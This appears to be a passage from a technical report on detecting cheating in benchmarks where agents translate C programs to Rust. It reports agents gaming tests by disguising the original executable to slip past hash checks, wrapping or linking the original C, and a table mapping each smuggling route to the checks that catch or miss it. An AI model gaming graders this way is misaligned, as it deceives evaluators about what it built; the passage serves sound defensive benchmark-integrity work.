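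Such a record doesn't show statically linked C. To check whether leftover C of this kind runs, the reviewer can use a debugger to stop the program whenever it reaches `adler_step`, or a profiler to measure how much time the program spends in each function.

### No published error rates

A search of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no translation benchmark or training environment that publishes a symbol audit and its error rates. It is therefore unknown how often the set rule misses wrappers or flags real ports. The closest published checks come from benchmarks in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version.

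Before testing on ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues use hashes to find and delete copies of the original program. A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents. Exact copies have the same hash, so this check finds them reliably, but it almost always misses copies that have been altered or recompiled.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on several ProgramBench tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Some agents disguised the original executable to get past that check, while others launched it from a thin wrapper or linked a precompiled library into the build. Linking a precompiled library is the closest of these to a Rust crate that links the original C, and a linker map would be direct evidence of it.

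Their own detection starts with text searches for calls that launch programs, the original project's copyright notice and file names, and precompiled files in the submission. The searches are designed to flag too much. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then reviews the results and may report cheating only if it can cite concrete evidence, such as a particular file or command.

Salle and colleagues used another language-model judge to check whether an agent's summary of its own work still contained the task's rules, and its verdicts closely matched a human's on 110 summaries. Their description of the judge that detects cheating doesn't include a comparison with a human. Yang and colleagues decided not to rely on their panel of judges because the judges' verdicts differed too often.

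Epoch AI tested its defences more directly by telling agents to cheat to get a high score on its MirrorCode benchmark, and none succeeded. This is good evidence for testing without the original program present, but it doesn't measure how well anyone can recognise C in a submitted binary.

*BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs on benchmarks and found attempts to cheat the scoring in 314. The benchmarks' records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score. The paper concludes that certifying a run requires both a static check of the test setup and evidence recorded during the run. Finding wrappers requires a similar combination, because symbols reveal C linked into the binary, and a record of system calls reveals C that the program loads or launches while running.

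Someone could measure the error rates with existing material. A few lines of Rust per public function could turn each TRACTOR library into a known wrapper, and C2Rust's output would supply known ports. The set rule would probably flag many of those ports because C2Rust keeps C symbols, but checking the linker map should clear them. The error rates would therefore need to be reported separately for each kind of port and each check.

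### Routes and checks

The table compares these checks with the earlier audit of files and the rebuild without the C, assuming that the grader builds the submission and records the test run.

| How the submission includes the C | Files, manifests and source | Set rule | Linker map and required libraries | Record of the test run | Rebuild without the C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C source and a build script | Finds the C file and script | Finds it if internal names remain | Finds the C object file | Nothing | Build fails |
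| Prebuilt archive | Finds the archive | Finds it if internal names remain | Finds the archive | Nothing | Build fails |
| Copy installed on the system | Finds the link instruction | Nothing if the library is shared | Finds the library | Shows the library opening if it is shared | Build fails |
| Third-party crate that contains the C | Finds the crate in the dependency tree | Finds it if internal names remain | Finds the C object file | Nothing, unless the crate uses a shared library | Build fails if the crate must compile C |
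| Library loaded at run time | May find the loading code | Nothing | Nothing | Shows the library opening | Tests fail |
| Child process | May find the launching code | Nothing | Nothing | Shows the program starting | Tests fail |
| Compiled C disguised as data or assembly code | May find an unusual block of data or assembly | Sometimes finds names | Usually nothing | Shows it only if the program loads or launches a file | Nothing |
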